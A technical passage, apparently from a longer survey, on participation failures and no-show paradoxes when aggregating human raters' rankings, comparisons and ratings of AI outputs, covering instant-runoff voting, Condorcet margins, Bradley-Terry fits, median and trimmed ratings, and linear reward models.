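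The literature is less clear about how few voters such a case needs. Mohsin describes the counterexample in *Minimal voting paradoxes* as having nine voters, but that paper appears to give 11 as the minimum for any IRV no-show paradox without ties, so Mohsin's count may exclude two abstainers.

Mohsin also gives a smaller counterexample with seven voters and three outputs, in which one voter gains by abstaining if ties go a certain way. It is a no-show paradox, but it doesn't contradict Felsenthal and Nurmi's claim. After the voter leaves, the new winner ties with the old one in the final round. She preferred the new winner, so before she left it must have beaten the old one head-to-head by a single vote. The old winner was therefore not a Condorcet winner, so the claim doesn't cover this case.

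No counterexample with three outputs can exist. X would miss the final against Z only if IRV eliminated X first. The raters who leave prefer Z to X, so none of them ranks X first. X keeps all its first places while the other outputs can only lose some, so X can't drop to last place. The same reasoning shows that Felsenthal and Nurmi are right about the two-round system, in which the two outputs with the most first places go straight to a final. With four or more outputs, IRV has middle rounds in which an output such as B can overtake X with transferred ballots, as B does among the sixteen raters.

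### How often it happens

Mohsin placed five outputs on the line at random 100,000 times to see how common his five-output mechanism is. In about 5.2% of placements, the third output won a final against the fourth, as the mechanism requires. About 19% of those, or roughly 1% of all placements, also met the rest of the condition. This is a lower bound on how often the paradox occurs, because the mirror image of the mechanism works equally well for raters at the right end, and other mechanisms can produce the same paradox.

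He then ran a broader search on synthetic profiles with a limited number of raters. For each profile, an optimisation program looked for any group, of any size and with any mixture of rankings, whose members would all prefer the winner chosen without them. He generated the profiles in four ways:

- *Line*: raters fall at random on a line with evenly spaced outputs and rank them by distance.
- *Equal favourites*: preferences are single-peaked, and each output is equally likely to be a rater's favourite.
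- *Equal rankings*: every ranking that fits the axis is equally likely.
- *Single-crossing*: raters draw their rankings at random from a single-crossing set.

The table gives the percentage of profiles in which such a group existed, based on 10,000 profiles for each entry.

| Outputs | Raters | Line | Equal favourites | Equal rankings | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
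| 3 | 100 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 70.8 | 67.6 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 100 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 65.7 | 17.6 |

How often raters can gain by leaving under IRV depends heavily on how many favour the ends of the axis. With three outputs, the line and equal favourites both give each output about a third of the first places. In a large pool, IRV then eliminates the middle output first about a third of the time. Whenever it does, enough raters from the losing end could leave to save the middle output and get a result they prefer, which accounts for the figures of about 31%. If all single-peaked rankings are equally likely, the middle output is the favourite of half the raters, and in a large pool IRV practically never eliminates it first. With nine outputs, 70 of the 256 single-peaked rankings put the middle output first,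 and only one puts each end output first.

This helps to explain why Kamwa, Merlin and Top reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found that single-peakedness drastically reduces no-show paradoxes for run-off rules, but they calculated the rates only for three candidates and under impartial anonymous culture. Under that model, some group of raters could gain by leaving in 1 in 36 (2.8%) of very large three-output pools that use IRV. That is less than a tenth of the rate on Mohsin's evenly populated line, so neither figure is a good guide to a real pool without knowing where its raters' favourites lie.

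Single-crossing profiles do better partly because one output often has a majority of first places. Mohsin counted the possible single-crossing sets of rankings for five outputs, and in 39.6% of them one output ranks first in more than half of the rankings. If each ranking has equal support, that output has a majority and no rater can gain by leaving.

The 95% figures mean that a computer with access to every ballot could nearly always find some group of raters that would gain by leaving together. A pool of 100 raters contains an enormous number of possible groups, and only one has to qualify. A quality filter doesn't search for such a group, so the chance that an ordinary removal backfires is far below 95%.

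Mohsin's last experiment comes closer to measuring that chance. He took 10,000 profiles with five outputs on the line and removed one, two or three raters with the same ranking. The most striking results were for raters with the ranking BACDE, whose favourite, B, is next to the left end and whose second choice, A, is the end itself. Removing one such rater produced a winner she liked better in 5.5% of profiles and one she liked less in 0.9%. Removing two gave 9.9% and 0.9%, and removing three gave 14.1% and 1.2%. The winner stayed the same in the remaining profiles.

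Raters nearer the centre had more reason to stay. Under IRV, removing one CBDAE rater gave her a winner she preferred in 0.9% of profiles and one she liked less in 7.1%. If we weight all eight possible rankings by the stretch of line that each covers, removing one rater at random improves the result for her about 2.6% of the time and worsens it about as often. Mohsin doesn't give the pool size for this experiment, and both rates would presumably fall in a larger pool. Under maximin, which always picks a weak Condorcet winner, removing a rater would never give her a winner she preferred on the same profiles.

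## How many raters must join or leave before the winner changes

Even when no rater can gain by leaving, the winner can change, because the median moves as raters join or leave. Changing the winner may take one rater or dozens, depending on how far ahead the winner is.

### A bound from head-to-head margins

Let $w$ be the Condorcet winner in a pool where each rater submits one ranking. Its margin over another output $x$ is the number of raters who prefer $w$ minus the number who prefer $x$. When one rater joins or leaves, each margin goes up or down by one. If $w$'s smallest margin is greater than $k$, all its margins stay positive after any $k$ raters join or leave, so $w$ is still the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet rule still selects it.

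Replacing one rater with another counts as two changes. A ballot that ranks two outputs as equal doesn't change the margin between them, so ties on ballots don't weaken the bound.

This bound is the best possible without more information about the newcomers. If $w$'s smallest margin is a lead of $m$ raters over $x$, then $m$ newcomers who prefer $x$ produce a tie, and one more puts $x$ ahead.

### Only the winner's neighbours matter on a shared axis

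When preferences are single-peaked, it is enough to check the outputs immediately to the left and right of $w$. Call the left neighbour $l$, and let $x$ be any output farther left. If a rater prefers $x$ to $w$, her favourite must lie to the left of $w$, because otherwise $w$ would be her favourite or lie between her favourite and $x$. Then $l$ is her favourite or lies between her favourite and $w$, so she also prefers $l$ to $w$.

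Everyone who prefers $x$ to $w$ therefore also prefers $l$ to $w$, so $w$'s margin over $x$ is at least as large as its margin over $l$. The same argument works on the right.

The raters who prefer $l$ to $w$ are exactly those whose favourites lie to the left of $w$. If there are $L$ of them among $n$ raters, $w$ beats $l$ by $(n-L)-L = n-2L$. With $R$ favourites to the right, its margin over the right neighbour is $n-2R$. So $w$ is safe as long as

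$$k < \min(n-2L,\; n-2R).$$

Suppose 101 raters share an axis, and 40 have favourites to the left of $w$, 25 like $w$ best and 36 have favourites to its right. The margins are 101 − 80 = 21 on the left and 101 − 72 = 29 on the right. $w$ still wins after any 20 raters join or leave, but 21 such changes can force a tie and 22 can make $w$ lose.

| Change to the pool | Left of $w$ | At $w$ | Right of $w$ | $w$ against its left neighbour |
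|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 36 | 61–40 |
| 21 who favour $w$ leave | 40 | 4 | 36 | 40–40 |
| 22 who favour $w$ leave | 40 | 3 | 36 | 39–40 |
| 22 from the right leave | 40 | 25 | 14 | 39–40 |
| 22 join on the left | 62 | 25 | 36 | 61–62 |

In the fourth row, $w$ loses although everyone who likes it best is still in the pool.

Unlike the guarantee that nobody loses by joining, the bound also holds if new raters ignore the axis. The argument about neighbours uses only the original 101 ballots to show that $w$ beats every other output by at least 21. Each new ballot, whatever its order, can reduce a margin by at most one, so $w$ still beats every other output after 20 arrivals, even if the new ballots create a cycle among the others.

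If the number of newcomers exceeds the bound and their rankings don't follow the axis, they can create a majority cycle as well as move the median. For example, 22 newcomers who rank the right neighbour first, the left neighbour second and $w$ last can create a cycle that includes $w$, which leaves no Condorcet winner.

### Margin of victory under instant-runoff voting

In the pool of fifteen raters, B's smallest pairwise margin is 3, over C, so B remains the Condorcet winner whichever two raters join. But adding two raters who rank A first, B second and C third changes the IRV winner.

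Election auditors use a different measure, the *margin of victory*. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the smallest number of ballots someone would have to alter to make a different candidate win, if every tie is broken the way that person wants. With two candidates, this is half the winner's lead, rounded up. Applying the same formula to the last round of an instant-runoff (IRV) count can give a number far above the true margin.

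In one example with 86 ballots, 40 rank the candidates ACBD, 21 rank them BCAD, 20 put C first and A second, and 5 rank them DBCA. IRV eliminates D, then C, and A beats B by 60 to 26, which suggests that 17 ballots would have to change to alter the result. But changing three ballots can make C win, even though C didn't reach the last round in the original count. If three of D's five supporters put C second instead of B, then B and C tie at 23 once D is eliminated. If B is eliminated next, all its ballots pass to C, which beats A by 46 to 40.

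The seat of Balmain in New South Wales had a similar result in 2011. The Greens won, but they had finished only 775 votes ahead of Labor in the second-to-last round. Changing 388 ballots could have eliminated them then, so the margin was at most 388, not the 1,239 suggested by their 2,477-vote lead over the Liberals in the last round.

To find the exact margin, a program has to consider every order of elimination that produces a different winner and calculate the fewest ballots that would have to change for each. Ten outputs can be eliminated in more than 3.6 million orders, so Blom and colleagues build the orders backwards from the winner and abandon a partial order as soon as it needs at least as many changes as the best solution found so far. No known method is fast in every case, but theirs took at most about five seconds on each of 29 American elections, including one with 36 candidates.

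The last round gave the correct margin in 26 of those 29 elections, but its errors could be large. In the 2009 Aspen City Council election, it gave a margin of 162 ballots when the true margin was 35.

Blom and colleagues also calculate how many ballots someone would have to add or remove to change the winner, which is more useful for a rater pool. In Aspen, adding 70 ballots or removing 70 could have changed the result. They suggest using the removal figure when officials know how many ballots are invalid but not which ones. A developer might have the same problem if a crowdwork platform reported some duplicate accounts without identifying them. If the removal figure is larger than the number of duplicates, the duplicates can't have decided the winner.

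These figures are minimums, and a larger change doesn't always have the same effect. *Single Transferable Vote and Paradoxes of Negative and Positive Involvement* (2024) describes a multi-seat election with 8,072 voters in which a candidate named Pews narrowly missed a seat. Adding from 483 to 4,329 ballots that rank him last would have given him a seat. A developer who tests only one batch size could therefore miss a reversal that a smaller batch would cause.

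### Worst cases and random changes

All these numbers apply when the most damaging raters join or leave, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose 22 of the 101 raters leave at random. Then $w$ loses only if all 22 come from the 61 who prefer it to its left neighbour, which has a probability of about 1 in 420,000. Even if 50 leave at random, $w$ stops being the Condorcet winner only about 1.6% of the time.

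But removals are sometimes correlated with raters' opinions. If raters who like short answers also work faster, a check that rejects very quick responses will remove more of them than of other raters. The true risk then lies between the figure for random removals and the worst case, and the developer has to look at who failed the check.

### Participation in noisy pools

Random variation in the ballots also affects how often participation fails. In *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, Xia (2021) models this with an adversary who picks each rater's probability distribution over rankings from a fixed set of distributions, trying to make a failure as likely as possible. Each rater then draws her ballot independently. Because the adversary can choose different distributions, the result covers a wide range of populations rather than a single assumed one.

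For four or more outputs and a large enough pool, the probability that no single rater would gain by leaving is

$$1 - \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

$\Theta$ means that the chance of a failure lies between two fixed multiples of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of raters halves both bounds. The result applies to IRV, Coombs' method, maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Black's rule, among others.

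The square root appears because one ballot can change the winner only when some part of the count is nearly tied. If raters are evenly divided between two outputs, their votes behave like coin flips, and the chance of an exact tie is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. That chance is about 8% with 100 votes and about 0.8% with 10,000.

The model requires every ranking to have some minimum probability, so it excludes populations whose preferences are always single-peaked. The stated rate also requires that some average of the allowed distributions makes all rankings equally likely. If none does, failures become rare even faster. The independence assumption is harder to defend for raters who discuss difficult cases with each other. The theorem doesn't give the two multiples, so nobody can use it to calculate the risk for a particular pool of 100 raters.

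No Condorcet rule can do much better than this. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) proves a lower bound for every voting rule under the same kind of model with at least four outputs. For any $B$ up to $\sqrt{n}$, the probability that the rule either misses a Condorcet winner or lets some group of up to $B$ raters gain by leaving is at least a fixed multiple of $B/\sqrt{n}$. The proof counts the profiles that contain a scaled-up version of the argument that begins with ten raters in a cycle.

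For single raters, this limit matches the rate that maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze already achieve, so a new rule could improve on them only by a constant factor. Xia conjectures that the limit is also the best possible for larger groups. Once groups can contain $\sqrt{n}$ raters (10 in a pool of 100, or 100 in a pool of 10,000), the risk no longer falls toward zero as the pool grows. The chance that an ordinary removal happens to pick such a group can be far smaller, as in the IRV simulations on a shared axis.

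Whether a failure rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is acceptable depends on the cost of a failure. Xia points out that if each failure led to a new vote, at a cost proportional to $n$, the expected cost would still grow with $\sqrt{n}$. The same applies to a developer who would have to repeat an annotation round after each failure.

Failures are rare in the available real data. Xia tested 315 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, for single raters who would gain by leaving. Such a rater existed in one set under IRV and two under Black's rule, but in none under maximin, ranked pairs or Schulze. Mohsin, Han and colleagues also tested 315 sets from PrefLib but allowed groups of any size (*Computational Complexity of Verifying the Group No-show Paradox*, 2024). They found one failure under IRV, one under Black's rule and none under maximin. Because a group can be a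 single rater, they should have found at least as many failures as Xia, so the two studies presumably broke ties differently for Black's rule.

Both failures that Mohsin and colleagues found for those rules involved only four voters ranking more than 30 options. AI evaluations often have few raters and many outputs, so the low overall failure rate is only modestly reassuring. In Mohsin and colleagues' simulations with Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, failures were less common when voters agreed more.

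### An audit for a rater pool

A developer who has the full rankings can test the pool directly instead of relying on general rates. Four checks cover most of the possible problems, and the table gives their results for the pool of fifteen, where B wins under both rules.

| Check | Maximin | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest arrivals or departures that can change the winner | 4, or 3 with a tie-break | 2, or 1 with a tie-break |
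| Single departures that change the winner | 0 of 15 | 0 or 5 of 15, by tie-break |
| Resampled pools that B wins | 76% | 56% |
| Smallest group that gains by leaving | none | none |

For a Condorcet rule, the head-to-head margins are enough for the first check. IRV requires the search over elimination orders. Under the Borda count with $m$ outputs, adding or removing one rater changes the gap between two totals by at most $m-1$ points, so the leader stays ahead after $k$ raters join or leave if $k(m-1)$ is smaller than its lead.

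These calculations assume that each rater casts one ballot. Removing a rater who compared models on many prompts removes all of that rater's ballots. If each rater can cast up to 50 ballots, a margin of 200 guarantees that the winner stays ahead only if no more than three raters leave.

For the leave-one-rater-out check, the developer removes each rater in turn and recounts. This is quick, and raters with identical rankings need only one recount between them. It is worth recording whether the winner changes and whether the removed rater prefers the new winner. In the pool of fifteen, removing any of the five raters who rank B first leaves A and B tied for last place under IRV. If the tie-break eliminates B, C wins. In that case, a third of the possible removals change the winner, but none of them benefits the removed rater.

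Resampling estimates how much the winner depends on which raters were in the pool. The developer repeatedly draws fifteen raters at random from the original fifteen, allowing repeats, and counts their ballots. The percentages in the table are exact probabilities for this procedure, with IRV ties broken by lot. B wins much less often under IRV because it can be eliminated first even when it is the Condorcet winner. In the pool of 101, $w$ remains the Condorcet winner in about 98% of resamples.

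Resampling should draw whole raters, each with all the comparisons they submitted. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably dislike them on every prompt, so her comparisons are not independent. Resampling comparisons one by one would usually make the winner look more secure than it is. Whole-rater resampling still can't predict the effect of recruiting from a new country or platform. Leaving out one recruitment source at a time gives a better idea of that effect.

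The last check is for groups of raters that would gain by leaving together. With many raters, there are far too many groups to try one by one. Mohsin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for IRV, maximin and Black's rule when the number of outputs can grow. An *integer program*, which searches for the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints, usually works much better than trying every group.

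For each losing output $b$, the integer program minimizes the number of raters removed to make $b$ win, and it may remove only raters who prefer $b$ to the current winner. Its main variables are the numbers of remaining raters with each ranking. For IRV, *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* gives the full set of constraints, with further variables that record which output is eliminated in each round and where its ballots go. In the experiments by Mohsin and colleagues, trying every group became impractical at about 50 raters, while the integer program's running time barely grew with the size of the pool when there were four outputs.

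In the seventeen-rater pool where IRV picks C, the smallest group that would gain by leaving is two ABC raters, or one if the tie-break favours B. The program can also ignore raters' preferences and find the smallest removal that changes the winner. In the original pool of fifteen, that is two of the raters who like B best, or one with a tie-break, even though no group in that pool would gain by leaving.

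Large pools often contain some group that would gain, so the size of the smallest such group matters more than whether one exists. Forty raters with nothing in common are unlikely to leave together, but three who all work in the same language could fail the same quality check on the same day.

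## Scores from pairwise comparisons and ratings

Under the Borda count, no group of raters can gain by leaving, so a developer doesn't need to search for one. The same is true of every *positional scoring rule*, which gives each place on a ballot a fixed number of points, never fewer than the place below it. But developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons or ratings, and rarely complete ballots. Whether the guarantee still holds then depends on who judges what and how the developer turns the answers into scores.

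### Why scoring rules satisfy participation

Let $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_m$ be the points for first place down to last. A rater who puts $a$ in place $j$ and $b$ in a lower place $k$ changes $a$'s lead over $b$ by

$$s_j - s_k \geq 0.$$

Her ballot therefore can't reduce the winner's lead over an output she likes less, so joining can't make that output win. Ties make no difference if the developer breaks them in a fixed order. The argument doesn't depend on anyone else's ballot, so the raters don't need to share an axis.

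### From Borda totals to Bradley-Terry scores

A Bradley-Terry fit inherits this guarantee if every pair of outputs has the same number of comparisons, $n$. Write $W_i$ for the number of comparisons that output $i$ wins and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the model's win probability at a score difference of $x$. At the maximum likelihood scores, each output's actual wins equal the wins the model predicts for it:

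$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

Adding $n/2$ to both sides, as if each output had also been compared with itself $n$ times and won half, makes the sum run over all the outputs. The right side is then the same increasing function of $\theta_i$ for every $i$, so an output with more wins has a higher score. On complete ballots, the number of wins is the Borda total.

A new rater who judges every pair once adds one comparison to each pair, so the data stay balanced. The Bradley-Terry winner is therefore the Borda winner both before and after she joins. Since Borda satisfies participation, Bradley-Terry also satisfies it in this case.

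This result is old. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) give similar proofs.

An output that never loses has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) show in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, if comparisons link all the outputs, a finite fit exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every output to every other. A developer can keep the scores finite by adding a small penalty on their squares. On balanced data, the penalty only adds another increasing term to the right side of the equation, so the order is still the Borda order.

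Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting does more damage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent alignment projects do this and treat the minority's answers as noise. Each output's win count is then the number of pairs in which a majority prefers it, so the fit reproduces Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule is a Condorcet rule, and no Condorcet rule can always satisfy participation when there are four or more outputs.

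### When raters judge only some pairs

Dai and Fleisig point out that when ballots are incomplete, nothing guarantees which raters judge which outputs. Suppose A beats C by 14 to 6, B beats C by 16 to 7, and nobody has compared A with B. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if an output has been compared with only one other, and each has won at least once, the fit matches the observed odds between them exactly. A's odds against C are 14/6, or 2.33, and B's are 16/7, or 2.29, so the fit ranks A above B.

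A rater with the ranking ABC now joins, but the developer shows her only B and C. She truthfully picks B.

| What she judges | A against C | B against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14–6 (odds 2.33) | 16–7 (odds 2.29) | A |
| B and C | 14–6 (odds 2.33) | 17–7 (odds 2.43) | B |
| A and C | 15–6 (odds 2.50) | 16–7 (odds 2.29) | A |

She has made her favourite lose to her second choice by taking part. Her opinion is the same in every row, so the assignment of pairs must be the cause. If the developer had shown her A and B instead, her answer would also have helped A.

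Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit has a strong form of monotonicity. Adding a win for one output over another raises the winner and lowers the loser relative to every other output. They describe this as a kind of participation incentive, because a rater's answer can move the scores only in the direction she wants. That is true of the two outputs she compares, but not of her whole ranking. Her answer that B beats C also raises B relative to A, which she prefers to B, so the failure in the table follows from their theorem.

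Showing her all three pairs would have kept A ahead. But even a complete set of answers can backfire when the existing comparisons are uneven. In a hand-worked example, A beats C and D by 5,200 to 4,800 each, and B beats them by 14 to 13 each. C and D have split 10,000 comparisons evenly, and nobody has compared A with B. With the scores of C and D set to 0, A scores 0.080 and B scores 0.074.

A rater with the ranking ABCD then judges all six pairs. B has so few comparisons that its two new wins outweigh its one loss to A and raise its score to about 0.107. A stays at about 0.080, so B wins. Something similar could happen whenever a developer adds a new model to a long-running comparison. Reweighting the pairs so that each counts equally doesn't restore the guarantee, because one answer still changes the win rate of a rarely compared pair more than that of a frequently compared one.

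Missing pairs can affect the ranking even if no rater joins. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls RLHF's sensitivity to the specific comparisons in a dataset a key limitation. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fit ranks A first if the developer never collects comparisons between C and A, but ranks B first if the missing pair is A and B.

### Merging two pools of comparisons

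Uneven comparisons can also reverse a verdict that two pools share. In this example, raters again compare A and B only with C.

| | A against C | B against C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 9–1 (odds 9.00) | 85–15 (odds 5.67) | A |
| Pool 2 | 30–70 (odds 0.43) | 2–8 (odds 0.25) | A |
| Merged | 39–71 (odds 0.55) | 87–23 (odds 3.78) | B |

Raters in the first pool dislike C, and raters in the second like it. Most of B's comparisons come from the first pool and most of A's from the second, so B looks stronger than A mainly because its comparisons with C came mostly from raters who dislike C. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

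C comes first in the second pool, so the two pools agree about A and B but not about the winner. Reinforcement, which concerns winners, can fail in the same way. If A had beaten C by 60 to 40 in the second pool and B had beaten C by 11 to 9, A would have won both pools. B would still win the merged data, with odds of 4.00 compared with 1.68 for A.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry and a large class of similar models violate *separability*, their term for the requirement that if two pools both rank one option above another, the merged pool does too. In their example, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both pools. C also beats B by 100 to 1 in the first pool, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. When the pools are merged, these two lopsided results outweigh A's narrow lead over C, so C ranks first, B second and A last.

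They consider this outcome perfectly sensible, and it seems reasonable, because neither pool alone had comparisons linking A to C through B. The reversal in the table is harder to defend, because the merger added no new link between A and B and only combined their results in different proportions.

How often merging datasets violates separability depends on the model. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*, which replaces Bradley-Terry's curve with one based on the normal distribution. With three outputs and the same number of comparisons for every pair, it violated separability in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets. Bradley-Terry never violates it on such balanced data, because it ranks outputs by their total wins, and merging datasets adds those wins.

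For the design in the table, it is enough that A and B have the same number of comparisons with C within each pool. The two pools can differ in size.

### Ratings

Ratings avoid the problem of missing pairs because a rater can score one output without comparing it with another. If every rater rates every output and the highest mean wins, participation holds for the same reason as under a scoring rule. A rater who gives A 5 and B 4 adds one point to A's lead in the totals, and every total is divided by the same number of raters.

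The median doesn't have this property. Suppose three raters rate A and B from 1 to 5, and then two more raters join, both giving A a 5 and B a 4.

| | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | A 3, B 2 | A 3.00, B 2.67 |
| Five raters | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | A 3, B 4 | A 3.80, B 3.20 |

Adding the two newcomers changes the median winner from A to B, although both prefer A. A still wins under the mean. The median depends only on the middle of each list. A has three ratings of 3 there, so two higher ratings leave its median at 3, while B's median rises from 2 to 4.

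*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes *Majority Judgment*, which ranks AI models by median grade and has a separate rule for ties. That rule wouldn't help in this example, because the medians aren't tied.

Dropping each output's highest and lowest rating before averaging can fail too. On a ten-point scale, suppose three raters give output A scores of 5, 5 and 5 and output B scores of 1, 4 and 10. After trimming, A wins by 5 to 4. If a fourth rater gives A 10 and B 9, A's trimmed mean stays at 5 but B's rises to 6.5, so B wins even though the new rater preferred A.

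Medians and trimming are attractive because they limit the effect of extreme ratings. Suppose three raters give A 4 and B 3, and a fourth gives A 1 and B 5. B has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3.25, although three of the four raters prefer A. On a scale from 1 to 5, one rater can change the gap between two totals by up to four points. A winner is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead when $k$ raters join or leave only if it leads by more than $4k$ points in total.

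Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing highly inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful.

If every rater scores every output, adding a rater who prefers A to B cannot move B's mean rating ahead of A's. This can happen when some raters don't score every output. Suppose A has ratings of 5 and 4, and B has ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, so A leads by 4.5 to 4.4. A new rater would give A a 4 and B a 2, but the developer shows her only A. Her rating lowers A's mean to 4.33, which puts B ahead.

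*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar effect in SCoRa, a method that estimates scores from comparisons and ratings together. A new observation raises a score if it is higher than the model predicted, lowers the score if it is lower, and leaves the score unchanged if it matches the prediction. A favourable rating can therefore lower an output's score if the model predicted an even better one. The paper also proves that SCoRa is monotone, meaning that increasing an existing rating never lowers the output's score, but this guarantee doesn't cover adding a new rating.

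### Majority favourites and near-duplicates

Borda satisfies participation, but a majority's favourite can lose under it. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B, and a developer then adds C, a copy of B with a small mistake in it. The same three raters now rank them ABC, and the other two rank them BCA. A gets 6 Borda points and B gets 7, so B wins. A Bradley-Terry fit to all their comparisons also puts B ahead, by about 0.3.

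*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes preference training based on Bradley-Terry as inheriting this failure to follow majorities from Borda. Noothigattu and colleagues found that, for three outputs whose majorities form a consistent order, Bradley-Terry contradicted that order in 16.6% of random datasets. A direct calculation for balanced comparisons gives exactly one in six. In half of those cases, the Condorcet winner loses first place, and in the other half only the second and third outputs swap.

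Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that Borda favours outputs that are acceptable to many raters over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that this rewards bland answers. Counting only first places would always select a majority's favourite, and it would still satisfy participation because it is also a positional scoring rule. But it ignores the rest of the ballot, and near-duplicate outputs then split first places between them.

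Near-duplicates are a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of one answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies how to keep near-duplicates from affecting the scores. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes it, the method represents responses as points in a space and weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Two near-duplicates together therefore get roughly the weight of one response. The method then weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights.

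With complete ballots, this reweighting preserves participation. The fit now orders outputs by a weighted Borda total, in which each output earns the weights of the outputs it beats, plus a constant equal to half its own weight. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then on her ballot $a$ beats $b$ and everything that $b$ beats, so her ballot still increases $a$'s lead over $b$.

The protection against near-duplicates assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as responses become more alike, so raters should be almost evenly split between two near-identical responses. The raters in the five-rater example are not, because all of them notice the mistake in C. With weights of one half for A and one quarter each for B and C, B still wins by 2.875 to 2.75. The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity.

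### Reward models

So far, each output has had its own score, which the fit can raise or lower freely. A reward model instead calculates every score from the same set of parameters, so a comparison between two outputs also affects the scores of the others. In the simplest case, the model represents each output as a list of numerical features and learns a weight for each feature. The score, called the reward, is the weighted sum of the features.

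*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear reward models can fail *unanimity*, so a model can give output B a higher reward than output A even when every rater prefers A. This can happen under Bradley-Terry and many other training objectives, even if every rater has ranked every output. The counterexample needs only two kinds of rater and six outputs.

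*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example of how a shared set of weights can cause this. The outputs are A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). One rater has weights of 0.5 and 1, so her rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.05 for C and 0 for B. If we fit two weights to her three pairwise comparisons, with the sum of their squares fixed at 1, the best fit is roughly (0.998, 0.055), which puts C below B. A is far from both other outputs, so the comparisons with A dominate the fit, and ranking C and B in the wrong order adds very little to the loss. With several raters, their disagreements limit the size of the weights in much the same way, even if the developer sets no limit.

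A unanimity failure of the kind Ge and colleagues found also implies a participation failure. In their example, every rater prefers output A to output B, but a linear model fitted to all the raters ranks B above A. A linear model fitted to only one of these raters can reproduce her whole ranking, so it ranks A above B. If the other raters are then added one at a time, the order must switch to B above A when one of them joins. If the developer is choosing between A and B, that rater gets a worse winner by joining, even though she judged every pair.

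This is consistent with *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), which shows that, for a wide class of preference-learning models, slightly strengthening the evidence for one output over another raises the first output's score relative to the second. Larger changes have the same effect under suitable convexity assumptions, which typically hold for linear rewards. But a new rater contributes many comparisons at once. Her comparison of the two outputs raises the relative score of the one she prefers, while her other comparisons can change the shared weights in a way that lowers it by more.

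*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) defines a stronger property, under which new evidence in favour of an output never lowers its score. Even this property doesn't guarantee participation. The rater who saw only B and C preferred A, but her comparison favoured B and raised B's score.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the unanimity problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also persist when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, if the weights have suitable limits.

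Ge and colleagues instead propose a different rule, *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, which fills the ranking from the top with the outputs that win the most majority contests. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule always selects a majority's first choice, but it violates separability and doesn't guarantee participation. If the features are rich enough to allow every ranking, it becomes Copeland's rule, which doesn't guarantee participation when there are four or more outputs.

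Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary training objective and change the data. Each comparison has a direction, given by the difference between the two outputs' features. They prove that linear reward models satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all the differences have the same length, and at least two raters have different weights. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. The model can still contradict a consistent majority order.

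For the Bradley-Terry objective, a short calculation shows that this setting restores participation too. The loss $\log(1+e^z)$ equals $z/2$ plus a function that is the same for $z$ and $-z$. When the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the second part depends only on the overall size of the learned weights, so the $z/2$ part alone determines their proportions. If rater $i$ has the list of weights $v_i$, the learned weights are proportional to

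$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The model therefore orders outputs by the sum of the raters' individual rewards, after scaling each rater's weights to the same size. If $a$ is ahead of $b$ and a new rater prefers $a$, she gives $a$ a higher reward than $b$, so $a$ stays ahead. This amounts to averaging complete ratings, even though the raters only made comparisons.

No real dataset covers all directions evenly. A developer can give every comparison the same length by dividing each difference by its length, but covering the directions evenly requires controlling which outputs raters see.

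## Whether raters' preferences over outputs are single-peaked

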